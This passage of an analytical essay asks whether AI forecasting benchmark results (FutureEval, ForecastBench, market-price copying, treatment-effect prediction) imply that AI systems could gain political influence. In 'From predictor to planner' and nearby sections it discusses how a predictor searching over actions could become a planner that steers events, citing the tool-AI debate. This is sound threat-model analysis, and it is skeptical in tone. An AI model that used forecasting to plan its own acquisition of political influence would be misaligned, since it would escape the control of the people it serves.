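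The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval because it has fewer questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck strongly affects who finishes first. Rank also depends partly on how many questions an entrant answers, which helps a program that never misses one. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 37th of 551 entrants. Only 51 entrants answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and they included the bot and all 36 who finished above it. Still, the bots of 2025 had the same advantage and did not win.

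### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions, half of them "dataset questions" and half "market questions". Dataset questions are about, for instance, whether a share price or an economic indicator will be higher on a given date. Software generates them by applying templates to regularly updated data from economic databases, Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and ACLED, which records armed conflict. Market questions come from four forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet or submit probabilities. The Institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up many figures.

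In November 2025 the developers of the AIA system reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. They tested it on two rounds of ForecastBench that had already resolved, and it scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. In such backtests, the answer may have been in the model's training text, or the model may find it through a search engine that misdates an article. The AIA team measured leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Because of the risk of leaks, *AI forecasting in 2026* treats parity claims from backtests as unproven.

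In July 2026, the Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, based on forecasts made before the outcomes were known. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The difference between its overall score and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, so two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by that much. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These are weaker grounds for calling those systems equal to superforecasters, because a test with too few questions can also miss real differences.

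About forty superforecasters took part in this comparison, forecasting only once, in July 2024. Since then, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions have resolved. The newer AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set was. The Institute warns that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time". It adds that the ranking may change as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

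Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week later, points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. It also criticizes the market questions. The Institute's own examples include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these dataset questions "in market clothing" and says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations on which there is little data.

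FutureEval addresses part of this criticism. Its professionals made their forecasts in 2026 and could talk to one another, yet they did not beat the bots by a statistically significant margin. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led "by a large margin", but that statement described the rounds up to mid-2025, and the spring 2026 results supersede it. However, Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and FutureEval does not address the complaint about questions.

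A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compared a single language model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. The objection is fair for single models but weaker for systems like Cassi's, which combine several models' forecasts.

The Institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should replace the old baseline. On 19 November, after talking to people at the Institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July comparison when he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions.

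### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar corresponds to a probability of about 36%. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions by repeating that probability. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

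Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August, worked out what copying is worth. ForecastBench publishes its results as an index:

index = (1 − √B) × 100

B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty. Higher is better, and answering 50% to every question would earn about 50. For market questions, the adjustment compares a forecaster's error with that of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Dominus used this adjustment to compute the score of an imaginary forecaster who submits the older market price given in the prompt unchanged.

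| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | about 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | about 76.6 |

Copying the market price is enough to get nearly four-fifths of the way from a score of 50 to Cassi's score. Standard models do worse than copying even when they are given the price, because the changes they make to it tend to be mistakes. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

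Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the market when tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus justifies omitting the correction by saying that others had named these two in advance. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute named because it had topped a long leaderboard, largely on the same results, so luck may already have contributed to its selection.

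The superforecasters also had the market price, and some referred to it in their written reasons, so the critique weakens both scores as evidence of foresight. It does not show that people forecast independently while AI systems copy. Half of the market questions also had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for any forecaster to improve on the price.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, a developer of forecasting systems, measures how much better one can predict outcomes from the market price and a model's forecast together than from the price alone. The unit is the nat, which is logarithmic like Metaculus's scores, and 0.01 nats corresponds to one point. Across 25 rounds, standard models added about 0.001 nats, or 0.1 points, and the amount did not grow between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters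 added about 0.09 nats, or nine points, but on a single round. Systems that do their own research did somewhat better than standard models, though Vaticinus calls that result fragile. These findings are compatible with Cassi's high score, since its system does its own research.

According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* ran a similar test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system matched the market, and according to its written reasoning for one meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI system's dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one correct forecast is little evidence of who is better in general.

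Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do more than copy market prices. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A system that only copied prices couldn't make money by betting against them. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost everything are less likely to share their results. The profit also isn't evidence of skill at political forecasting unless the bets were political.

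A forecaster's dependence on market prices matters more for political influence than for a leaderboard. A lobbyist who wants to know whether a particular backbencher is wavering will find no market on it. A forecaster whose accuracy comes mostly from prices and other people's published estimates will be less useful for such a question than for the ones it was scored on. Nobody has published a score for Cassi's system without the market price, so we don't know how much its score would drop.

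### What the questions are about

Politics is only part of what these tests cover. Of the 17 categories of question in the spring FutureEval, four were politics, geopolitics, elections and law, and others included sport, space, cryptocurrencies and natural science. Metaculus's analysis gives no scores by category. Its typical examples ask how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing, and what petrol will cost in April. Among ForecastBench's sources of dataset questions, only ACLED is mainly about politics, and its questions concern counts of violent events. A system could match the professionals overall while forecasting politics worse than they do, if it did better on other subjects.

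One study suggests that language models forecast politics less reliably than some other subjects. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) put 42 questions to language models about the first days of the Middle East war that began in February 2026. The war started after the models' training ended, and at each of 11 points in the conflict the researchers gave them only the news available by then. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous situations with many actors, such as the succession to Iran's Supreme Leader. The researchers did not intend the study as a forecasting benchmark, and stronger systems have appeared since. But it is one of the few studies that separate politics from other subjects, and its result suggests that a general forecasting score may overstate how well a model forecasts politics.

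Alexander reports that top AI and human forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Unlike a single miss, repeated errors in the same direction are proof of bad forecasting. Past frequencies are misleading when the subject is changing quickly, and they might also mislead forecasters about an unprecedented political upheaval.

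These forecasting tests cover weeks or months, while someone trying to gain power would often have to plan over years. Questions in the spring tournament opened between 7 January and 15 April and resolved by the end of May, so none looked even five months ahead. ForecastBench ranks a new system on its main leaderboard 50 days after submission, so the first ranking rests on about seven weeks of outcomes. Over such periods most governments stay in office and most bills do not advance, so predicting no change earns many points.

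The evidence supports a narrower premise than the argument needs. The best AI systems are about as accurate as skilled people on mixed sets of short-term questions, and training data can't explain their results on live questions. Their accuracy on political questions without access to market prices remains largely unmeasured.

Almost none of the questions depend on anything the forecaster does. A bot has no control over Tesla's sales or the price of petrol, for example. The organisers also try to keep forecasts from influencing the events. Metaculus keeps the professionals' forecasts private and hides the bots' forecasts from the professionals. This makes the scores fairer, but it also means they measure only passive prediction.

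## Predicting an event and predicting the effect of an action

A bot that gives a government a 15% chance of falling makes a passive prediction. Someone who wants the government to fall needs interventional predictions, such as the chance that it falls if a newspaper publishes the finance minister's tax returns. Inferring political influence from forecasting accuracy requires assuming that a system good at passive prediction is also good at interventional prediction.

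The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that distinguishes these two kinds of prediction. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X has happened, for whatever reason. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. A storm is more likely when a barometer is falling, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely. Dahl's M, his measure of A's power over B, is a difference between two of Pearl's "do" probabilities.

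Some decisions need only passive prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with one who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. They write the value of an action as

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

X₀ is the action, Y is the outcome (rain) and π is the payoff. ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the action, which for an umbrella depends on whether it rains. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a good weather forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on ∂Y/∂X₀, its effect on the rain.

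Kleinberg and colleagues use hip and knee replacement as their example of an umbrella problem. The operation is painful and its benefits take months to appear, so it is futile for a patient who will die within the year. Using Medicare records, they predicted which patients would die one to twelve months after surgery. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, which would have made the question causal.

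A firm deciding whether to move money abroad before an election has an umbrella problem. It needs only a forecast of who will win, so a system with a high tournament score could help it a great deal. Anyone who wants to change the winner has a rain-dance problem, because they need to predict how an action would affect the result.

### The attack ads

In 100 hypothetical election races, half are hard for the party's candidate and half are easy. Candidates in trouble tend to run attack ads, while those comfortably ahead mostly don't.

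| Races | Number | Won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with ads | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Hard, without ads | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Easy, with ads | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Easy, without ads | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| All with ads | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| All without ads | 50 | 34 | 68% |

Ads add ten points in hard races and ten points in easy ones. Yet candidates who run them win 42% of the time and candidates who don't win 68%, because the ads are concentrated in the hard races. To get the interventional probabilities, we weight the hard and easy races by their share of all races, which is one half each:

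P(win | do(ads)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.60

P(win | do(no ads)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.50

This calculation is right only if nothing besides difficulty affects both the decision to run ads and the result.

A forecaster who can see the ads but not the party's private polls should give candidates with ads a 42% chance of winning and the rest a 68% chance. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if the party took them as advice, it would pull its ads from the 50 races that have them, expecting to win 13 more seats. It would instead win five fewer, which can decide who governs in an evenly divided parliament.

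A forecasting tournament would be very slow to identify the forecasters who avoid this mistake. A forecaster who sees only the ads can expect a Brier score of 0.2306. One who knows which races are hard but ignores the ads gives probabilities of 28% and 82% and can expect 0.1746. One who knows both the difficulty and the effect of the ads can expect 0.1730. Knowing the effect of the ads, which is what the party wanted to learn, therefore improves the expected score by only 0.0016, and it would take nearly 1,400 such races for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Knowing the effect of an action does little to improve a tournament score when other factors explain most of the variation in results, as they usually do in politics.

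In a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post on AI forecasters, Alexander describes the same problem with presidential candidates. A Democratic adviser asks an AI for the party's chance of winning if it nominates Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, and if it nominates Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing congresswoman. The AI reasons that socialists do better in economic crises, so her nomination would be a sign of a crisis, which voters would blame on the Republican president. It answers 90% for her and 50% for him. Both answers could be correct even if Newsom were the stronger candidate in all circumstances. Suppose he would win 95% of the time in a crisis and 50% otherwise, while she would win 90% and 40%. If the party would nominate her only in a crisis and him only without one, the correct forecasts are 90% for her and 50% for him, and an adviser who chose the candidate with the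 higher forecast would pick the weaker one.

Alexander thinks people can ask an AI forecaster for the causal answer directly. After he sent a draft to FutureSearch, the company added a feature for explicitly causal conditional questions. This makes the question unambiguous, but Alexander concedes that the answer is still hard to grade. If the Democrats nominate Newsom, nobody will find out how Ocasio-Cortez would have done. FutureSearch's record on ordinary questions is based on observed outcomes, so it can't show that the causal answers are accurate.

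### Grading a forecast of an effect

*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of numerical series, starts from the difficulty of checking whether a forecast responds correctly to a change. Doing so requires knowing what happens under deliberately chosen settings, which real data seldom show. Researchers in causal inference have long used simulators instead, because they can compute the exact effect of any intervention in a simulator.

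*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) applies the idea to language models by running a simulated world twice, with and without an intervention. In its pilot runs, the intervention was either a switch of government to a republic or a gift of 500 to the treasury. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much less accurately when the government switched to a republic. When the researchers substituted a condition that changed nothing, its accuracy was about the same as without an intervention, so the conditional wording of the question did not cause the drop. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single pilot in a toy world, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models. Still, it shows that a model that forecasts adequately in an undisturbed world can go wrong when someone intervenes.

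Outside simulators, the best way to check a prediction about an action's effect is a randomised experiment. If a coin flip determines who sees an ad, the difficulty of the race can't influence both who sees it and how they vote, so P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)). The treatment effect is the average difference between outcomes with the ad and without it. A forecaster who predicts that difference before the results come out has made an interventional prediction that can be scored.

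### From predictor to planner

There is a good argument that passive and interventional prediction are less separate than they appear in the attack-ad example. The 42% and 68% in that example depend on candidates' habits. If the party began choosing at random where to run ads, the pattern would reverse, and a forecaster who relied on it would become less accurate than one who knew what the ads do. Over enough different elections, knowing causes improves accuracy. Language models' training data also includes many reports of experiments and memoirs by people who ran campaigns.

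Suppose, then, that a system can predict the result of any action. It can list possible actions, predict the result of each and pick the best:

best action = the a that maximises P(Y | do(a))

A programmer could write this loop in a few lines. Nobody would have to train the system to scheme or bargain, because searching over possible actions and predicting their effects would already amount to planning.

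People have argued about this since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that developers build AI as a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a driver can judge a route at a glance, but nobody could judge a far more complicated plan just by reading it, so a great deal would depend on how the software ranked the plans. They disagreed about safety, but both took for granted that a system able to predict consequences could also find the action with the best ones. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. If a system can find the best action by predicting the consequences of many possible actions, a good enough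 predictor needs little more than a goal in order to steer.

The argument assumes that a system can predict the effects of actions, so it can't show that tournament winners can do this. If we run the same loop with P(Y | X) in place of P(Y | do(X)), the output is to pull the party's ads. That advice is wrong, and a faster search wouldn't correct it.

Interventional forecasts can identify an effective action only if it is among the candidates. Tournament forecasters never have to propose candidates, because the organisers write the questions. Language models can generate them, and a thousand drafts of a campaign slogan will probably include some good ones. For other aims, good actions are rare. If one idea in a thousand would bring the government down, a list of 100 ideas has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a list of 1,000 has about a 63% chance. The idea that works may also depend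 on a fact that isn't recorded in any text, such as an old quarrel between two ministers.

The number of forecasts needed grows quickly with the length of the plan. At the $8 per question that FutureSearch charged Alexander, comparing 1,000 slogans would cost $8,000, which any national campaign could afford. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions, and forecasting them all would cost $80 billion. Real planners avoid checking every version by dropping weak openings early, using cheap models for a first pass, and deciding later steps as they reach them. These methods make long plans affordable, but they rely on judging unfinished plans, which is an additional skill.

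The action with the highest forecast is also often one that the system has overrated, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose the true effects of 100 messages on voters have a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, both normally distributed. The message with the top forecast will look about 5.6 points better than average but will really be about 1.1 points better. A perfect forecaster would find a message 2.5 points better than average. If the system searches through 1,000 messages instead, the top message will look about 7.2 points better than average, but its real advantage will rise only to about 1.4 points.

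The search is still useful despite errors of this sort, because it gains 1.1 points. In this simple model, the gain is the correlation between forecasts and true effects (0.45 here), times the spread of the true effects, times a factor that grows slowly with the number of options. The search does worse when the errors are larger for strange actions than for ordinary ones. A system may be off by two points on a slogan and by thirty on a forged letter to a coalition partner, because it has seen thousands of slogans and hardly any such letters. The highest forecast will then often belong to a strange action that the system has badly misjudged.

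Opponents make the effect of an action even harder to predict. In the example, the ten-point gain from ads comes from races in which rivals behaved as usual. If the party starts running ads everywhere, its rivals may buy their own or complain to the regulator, and they may consult the same AI system to decide. The forecast has to account for their response, and strategy games test the ability to do this more directly.

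The argument is therefore most convincing for a single cheap action that has many variants and faces no organised opposition, such as choosing the wording of a leaflet. Most of the evidence on predicting effects also comes from such cases.

### How well people predict effects

Political professionals are poor at predicting which messages will persuade the public. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, collected 172 messages on 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt and increasing border security. The messages came from sources like advocacy groups' voter guides and politicians' social media accounts, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). One message supported legalising cannabis with a poll in which 66% of Americans favoured it.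 The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three of the issues or to read none, and then asked for their opinions.

Broockman and colleagues also asked 1,524 campaign staff, pollsters and advocates, along with 21,247 members of the public, how well each message would work. Of the professionals, 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Professionals with long experience or expertise in the issue didn't predict any better.

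This result suggests that whatever influence these professionals have comes from something other than foreseeing which message will work, such as the money to repeat it. Because the professionals predicted so poorly, an AI system could easily beat them, but it might not gain much by doing so. If the 172 messages were all about equally persuasive, even a perfect forecaster could do little by choosing among them. The measured effects were also noisy, with fewer than 400 observations per message, so a perfect forecaster would sometimes have looked wrong.

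Behavioural scientists have a mixed record of predicting which treatments will work. A megastudy tests many treatments on the same outcome, so it is a good way to check whether anyone can pick the best one. A 2021 megastudy led by Katherine Milkman tested 54 programmes to get gym members to exercise, and the outside judges she consulted failed to predict which would work best. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed five studies in which 640 professionals forecast experimental results. The professionals did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that no treatment has any effect, and often did worse.

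*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) is more encouraging. It analyses 53,298 forecasts posted on a prediction platform for social scientists. In the 66 projects with known results, forecasters overestimated the effects, but the average forecast predicted the actual effect quite well. Confident forecasters did worse. People who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, and the paper identifies a group of "superforecasters".

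Averaging forecasts removes many individual mistakes. Forecasters can also rank treatments correctly while overestimating their effects. Someone who triples every true effect ranks the treatments perfectly but has larger errors than someone who always answers zero. The ranking matters more to a planner, but expertise seems to help least there. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) found that experts as a group were more accurate than non-experts but no better at ranking the treatments. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople forecast how seven messages would affect Republicans and Democrats. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects.

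The argument requires that people who are good at forecasting events also be good at forecasting effects, but none of these studies tests this. A project on the funding website Manifund does. In *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a researcher distinguishes "state" forecasts of what the world will look like from "impact" forecasts of the difference an action makes, and notes that most forecasting research covers only state forecasts. The researcher planned to pay people with strong records on state forecasts to predict the long-run results of randomised trials. Fewer took part than the researcher had hoped, partly because $50 an hour was too little for many forecasters. The experienced forecasters nevertheless outperformed academics, according to a later report on Manifund.

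This is the most direct support for the premise from human forecasters, but the sample is small, and Bowen's results suggest that academics are not hard to beat. Experienced forecasters may also have been more accurate because they expected small effects, which doesn't show which treatment to choose.

### How well language models predict effects

Language models have improved on this record. In a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate survey respondents' answers with and without a treatment. The differences between its answers correlated 0.85 with the measured effects across 70 survey experiments. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments in real-world settings. The errors were concentrated in studies of complex social issues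 such as ethnicity and social norms, which are a large part of politics. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the model's training data may have included some of the results.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) removes much of that worry. Vivalt gave models the published plans for studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and tested each model only on results first released after its training data ended. The models had no internet access. The most recent one, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers.

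| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

These errors are in squared standard deviations of the outcome. Half of Astra's forecasts missed by less than 0.053 standard deviations. The models also gave a range for each effect that they expected to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. A planner could use those ranges to lower its estimates for the unusual actions that a search tends to overrate.

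This is strong evidence that AI systems can make interventional predictions. How much it helps someone seeking political influence depends on the action. In an evenly split vote, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points. A campaign choosing between two leaflets whose effects differ by one point would learn little from forecasts with errors of that size, unless both forecasts were off in the same direction. Economists had also already chosen the treatments, described them in detail and judged them worth the cost of a trial. A planner searching through its own ideas would have to judge many that no researcher would fund. Political actions can also provoke organised opposition, which offering shoppers a new price in an experiment does not.

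*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models predicted each person's beliefs, support for climate policy and willingness to act. Compared with those of standard statistical methods, their errors were only 7% larger on individual responses but more than twice as large on the treatment effects.

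Li and Ji then chose prompts by how accurately each one predicted the responses of people in the control group, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The prompt that showed the model examples of similar respondents predicted individual responses most accurately for all three models, but it made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the predicted effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points. A prompt that asked the model to reason from a psychological theory of environmental values made the predicted effects more accurate in eight of nine comparisons, but choosing prompts by their accuracy on the control group would not reliably have led to it.

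One problem was that the models tied action too closely to belief. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among the human participants and 0.39 in the models' predictions. A campaign that relied on such a model could mistake a message that wins agreement for one that gets people to vote. GPT-4o-mini and the other two models in the study were weak even by the standards of 2025, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones do much better. But the finding about selection does not depend only on the models' strength. A developer who tunes a system to predict what people do may get one that is worse at predicting what would change their behaviour.

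Targeting raises a related problem because it requires knowing whose mind a message would change. According to *The AI interviewer*, when researchers had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when an argument about jobs persuades one kind of minister but puts off another.

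Very few studies deal with anything resembling a government decision. The closest is *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o played participants in three foreign policy experiments. One tested whether people reject a proposal because it comes from an adversary. Participants decided alone, as a group of equals, or as advisers to a leader who made the final choice. When they decided alone, the model matched the human result in all three experiments. In groups, the simulated effect had the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least five matches about 11% of the time. The human experiments were published in 2022 and tested famous biases, so GPT-4o's training data probably covered both. Zhu and colleagues recommend the method only for choosing which treatments to test on people.

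For many political actions, testing works better than forecasting. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. It was difficult to predict which ads would persuade, and experiments helped the campaigns find out. Most of the benefit went to campaigns with enough money to show the most persuasive ads widely. An AI system with a budget for experiments could therefore choose good ads without predicting their effects, and might outperform a better forecaster that lacked the budget.

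Experiments can't replace foresight when an action is possible only once. A plotter who offers a wavering member of parliament a ministry can't first test the offer on a random half of a group of identical members. Leadership challenges, coalition talks and treaty negotiations are mostly like this. The actor has to rely on a forecast of the action's effect, and nobody can check how good that forecast was without a trial.

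## Accurate forecasters and influential people

If accurate forecasting gives people influence, or depends on the same abilities, accurate forecasters should be more influential than other people. Nobody can test this on AI systems yet, because none has a record of holding political influence. Humans have long records of both forecasting and influence, and Cronbach and Meehl would treat a correlation between the two as one piece of evidence that a forecasting score indicates influence.

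### Famous experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic predictions from economists, journalists, historians and other experts. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election, based on how likely each seemed. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. By then he had about 82,000 predictions from 284 people, some on their own specialities and some on subjects they knew little about.

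On average the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. A doctorate, policy experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. According to a summary from Marquette University Law School, fame was the only consistent predictor of accuracy, and the more famous experts made worse forecasts. In The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock concludes that his results favour the sceptics, who thought newspapers and broadcasters cared more about pleasing an audience than about weeding out commentators with bad records.

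Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. In WNYC's *The guessing game*, he says hedgehogs have made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but are clearly less accurate on average than foxes. Wrong predictions do hedgehogs little harm, and Tetlock says they typically belong to political movements.

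Overconfidence can win a commentator attention while making their forecasts less accurate. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock recalls that in 2016 the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of becoming president, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or more. If 70% was right, a forecast of 95% had a worse expected Brier score than a forecast of 70% (0.27 against 0.21, where lower is better). But Clinton would have won seven times in ten, and the overconfident commentator would then have looked like the better forecaster. An audience that judges commentators by the last election instead of their average score will usually reward overconfidence.

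Part of the famous experts' poor record may therefore come from exaggeration rather than a lack of insight, as it did for one forecaster in the example of 100 governments.

The way people become experts could also have produced some of the negative correlation. People can build careers as experts by forecasting accurately or by speaking well on television, but those who can do neither seldom become experts. Their absence from the sample makes fame and accuracy negatively correlated among experts, even if the two are unrelated in the wider population.

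Fame is a poor measure of power, since a television pundit with a large audience may change no decisions and an official unknown outside the ministry may settle the wording of a law. Tetlock's result is evidence against the idea that accuracy reliably brings an audience, but it is much weaker evidence about who influences decisions.

### What makes forecasters accurate

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed 743 of the project's forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events over two years. The sponsor chose the questions, which included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012.

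Forecasting accuracy was a stable trait. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups' accuracy stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions for the rest of the two years. Some people are therefore skilled at forecasting politics, and a researcher could in principle check whether they also have influence.

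The correlations below show what went with accuracy. A positive number means that forecasters with more of the trait were more accurate.

| Trait or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
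| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |

Together, these seven factors accounted for about 41% of the variation in accuracy. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness accounted for about 10% on their own, while the two working habits, updating forecasts and taking time over them, accounted for about 29%.

The researchers assigned people to teams and to training at random, so those two correlations reflect real effects. The correlation with updating is harder to interpret. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, frequent updaters were no more accurate than others, so their advantage came from revising their forecasts as news arrived. Few people did this, and the average was 1.58 forecasts per question.

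Practice seems to have made up for some differences in ability. Scores on a pattern-recognition test correlated 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 with accuracy on the last 50. But people who answered more questions weren't more accurate, so whatever people learned probably came from working at the questions and seeing their scores.

Much of a person's forecasting score thus reflects diligence. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created" and counts motivation and commitment among the reasons for their success.

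### What brings people influence

Forecasting tournaments penalise overconfidence on every question, but in groups it helps people gain status. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) found that highly confident people reached higher status whether or not their ability justified the confidence. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013), in *When overconfidence is revealed to others*, point out that the groups in the earlier work were unlikely to discover anyone's true ability. In their own three studies, the groups did find out, and members still viewed the overconfident people positively.

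Workplace researchers have a measure that sounds closer to politics, called "political skill". Gerald Ferris and colleagues define it as the ability to understand other people at work and use that understanding to influence them. Their questionnaire, published in 2005, covers social astuteness, interpersonal influence, networking and apparent sincerity. Munyon and colleagues (2015) pooled many studies and found that people who score higher tend to perform better in their jobs and have better reputations and more successful careers.

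Of the four parts, only social astuteness resembles forecasting, because an astute person can predict how a colleague will react to a proposal. But people usually rate themselves on the questionnaire, so someone who is confident but not astute can also score high. The outcomes are mostly promotions and good reviews, which don't measure whether the same skill changes votes in a parliament.

Better data on people who hold power come from Sweden. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the records of everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010 to the results of tests that the army gave nearly all Swedish men at 18 or 19. The men took a written test of general intelligence, and a psychologist interviewed them, rated their social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability, and gave them a leadership score. Nearly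 all of them took the tests before they held any office, so holding office can't have produced the scores.

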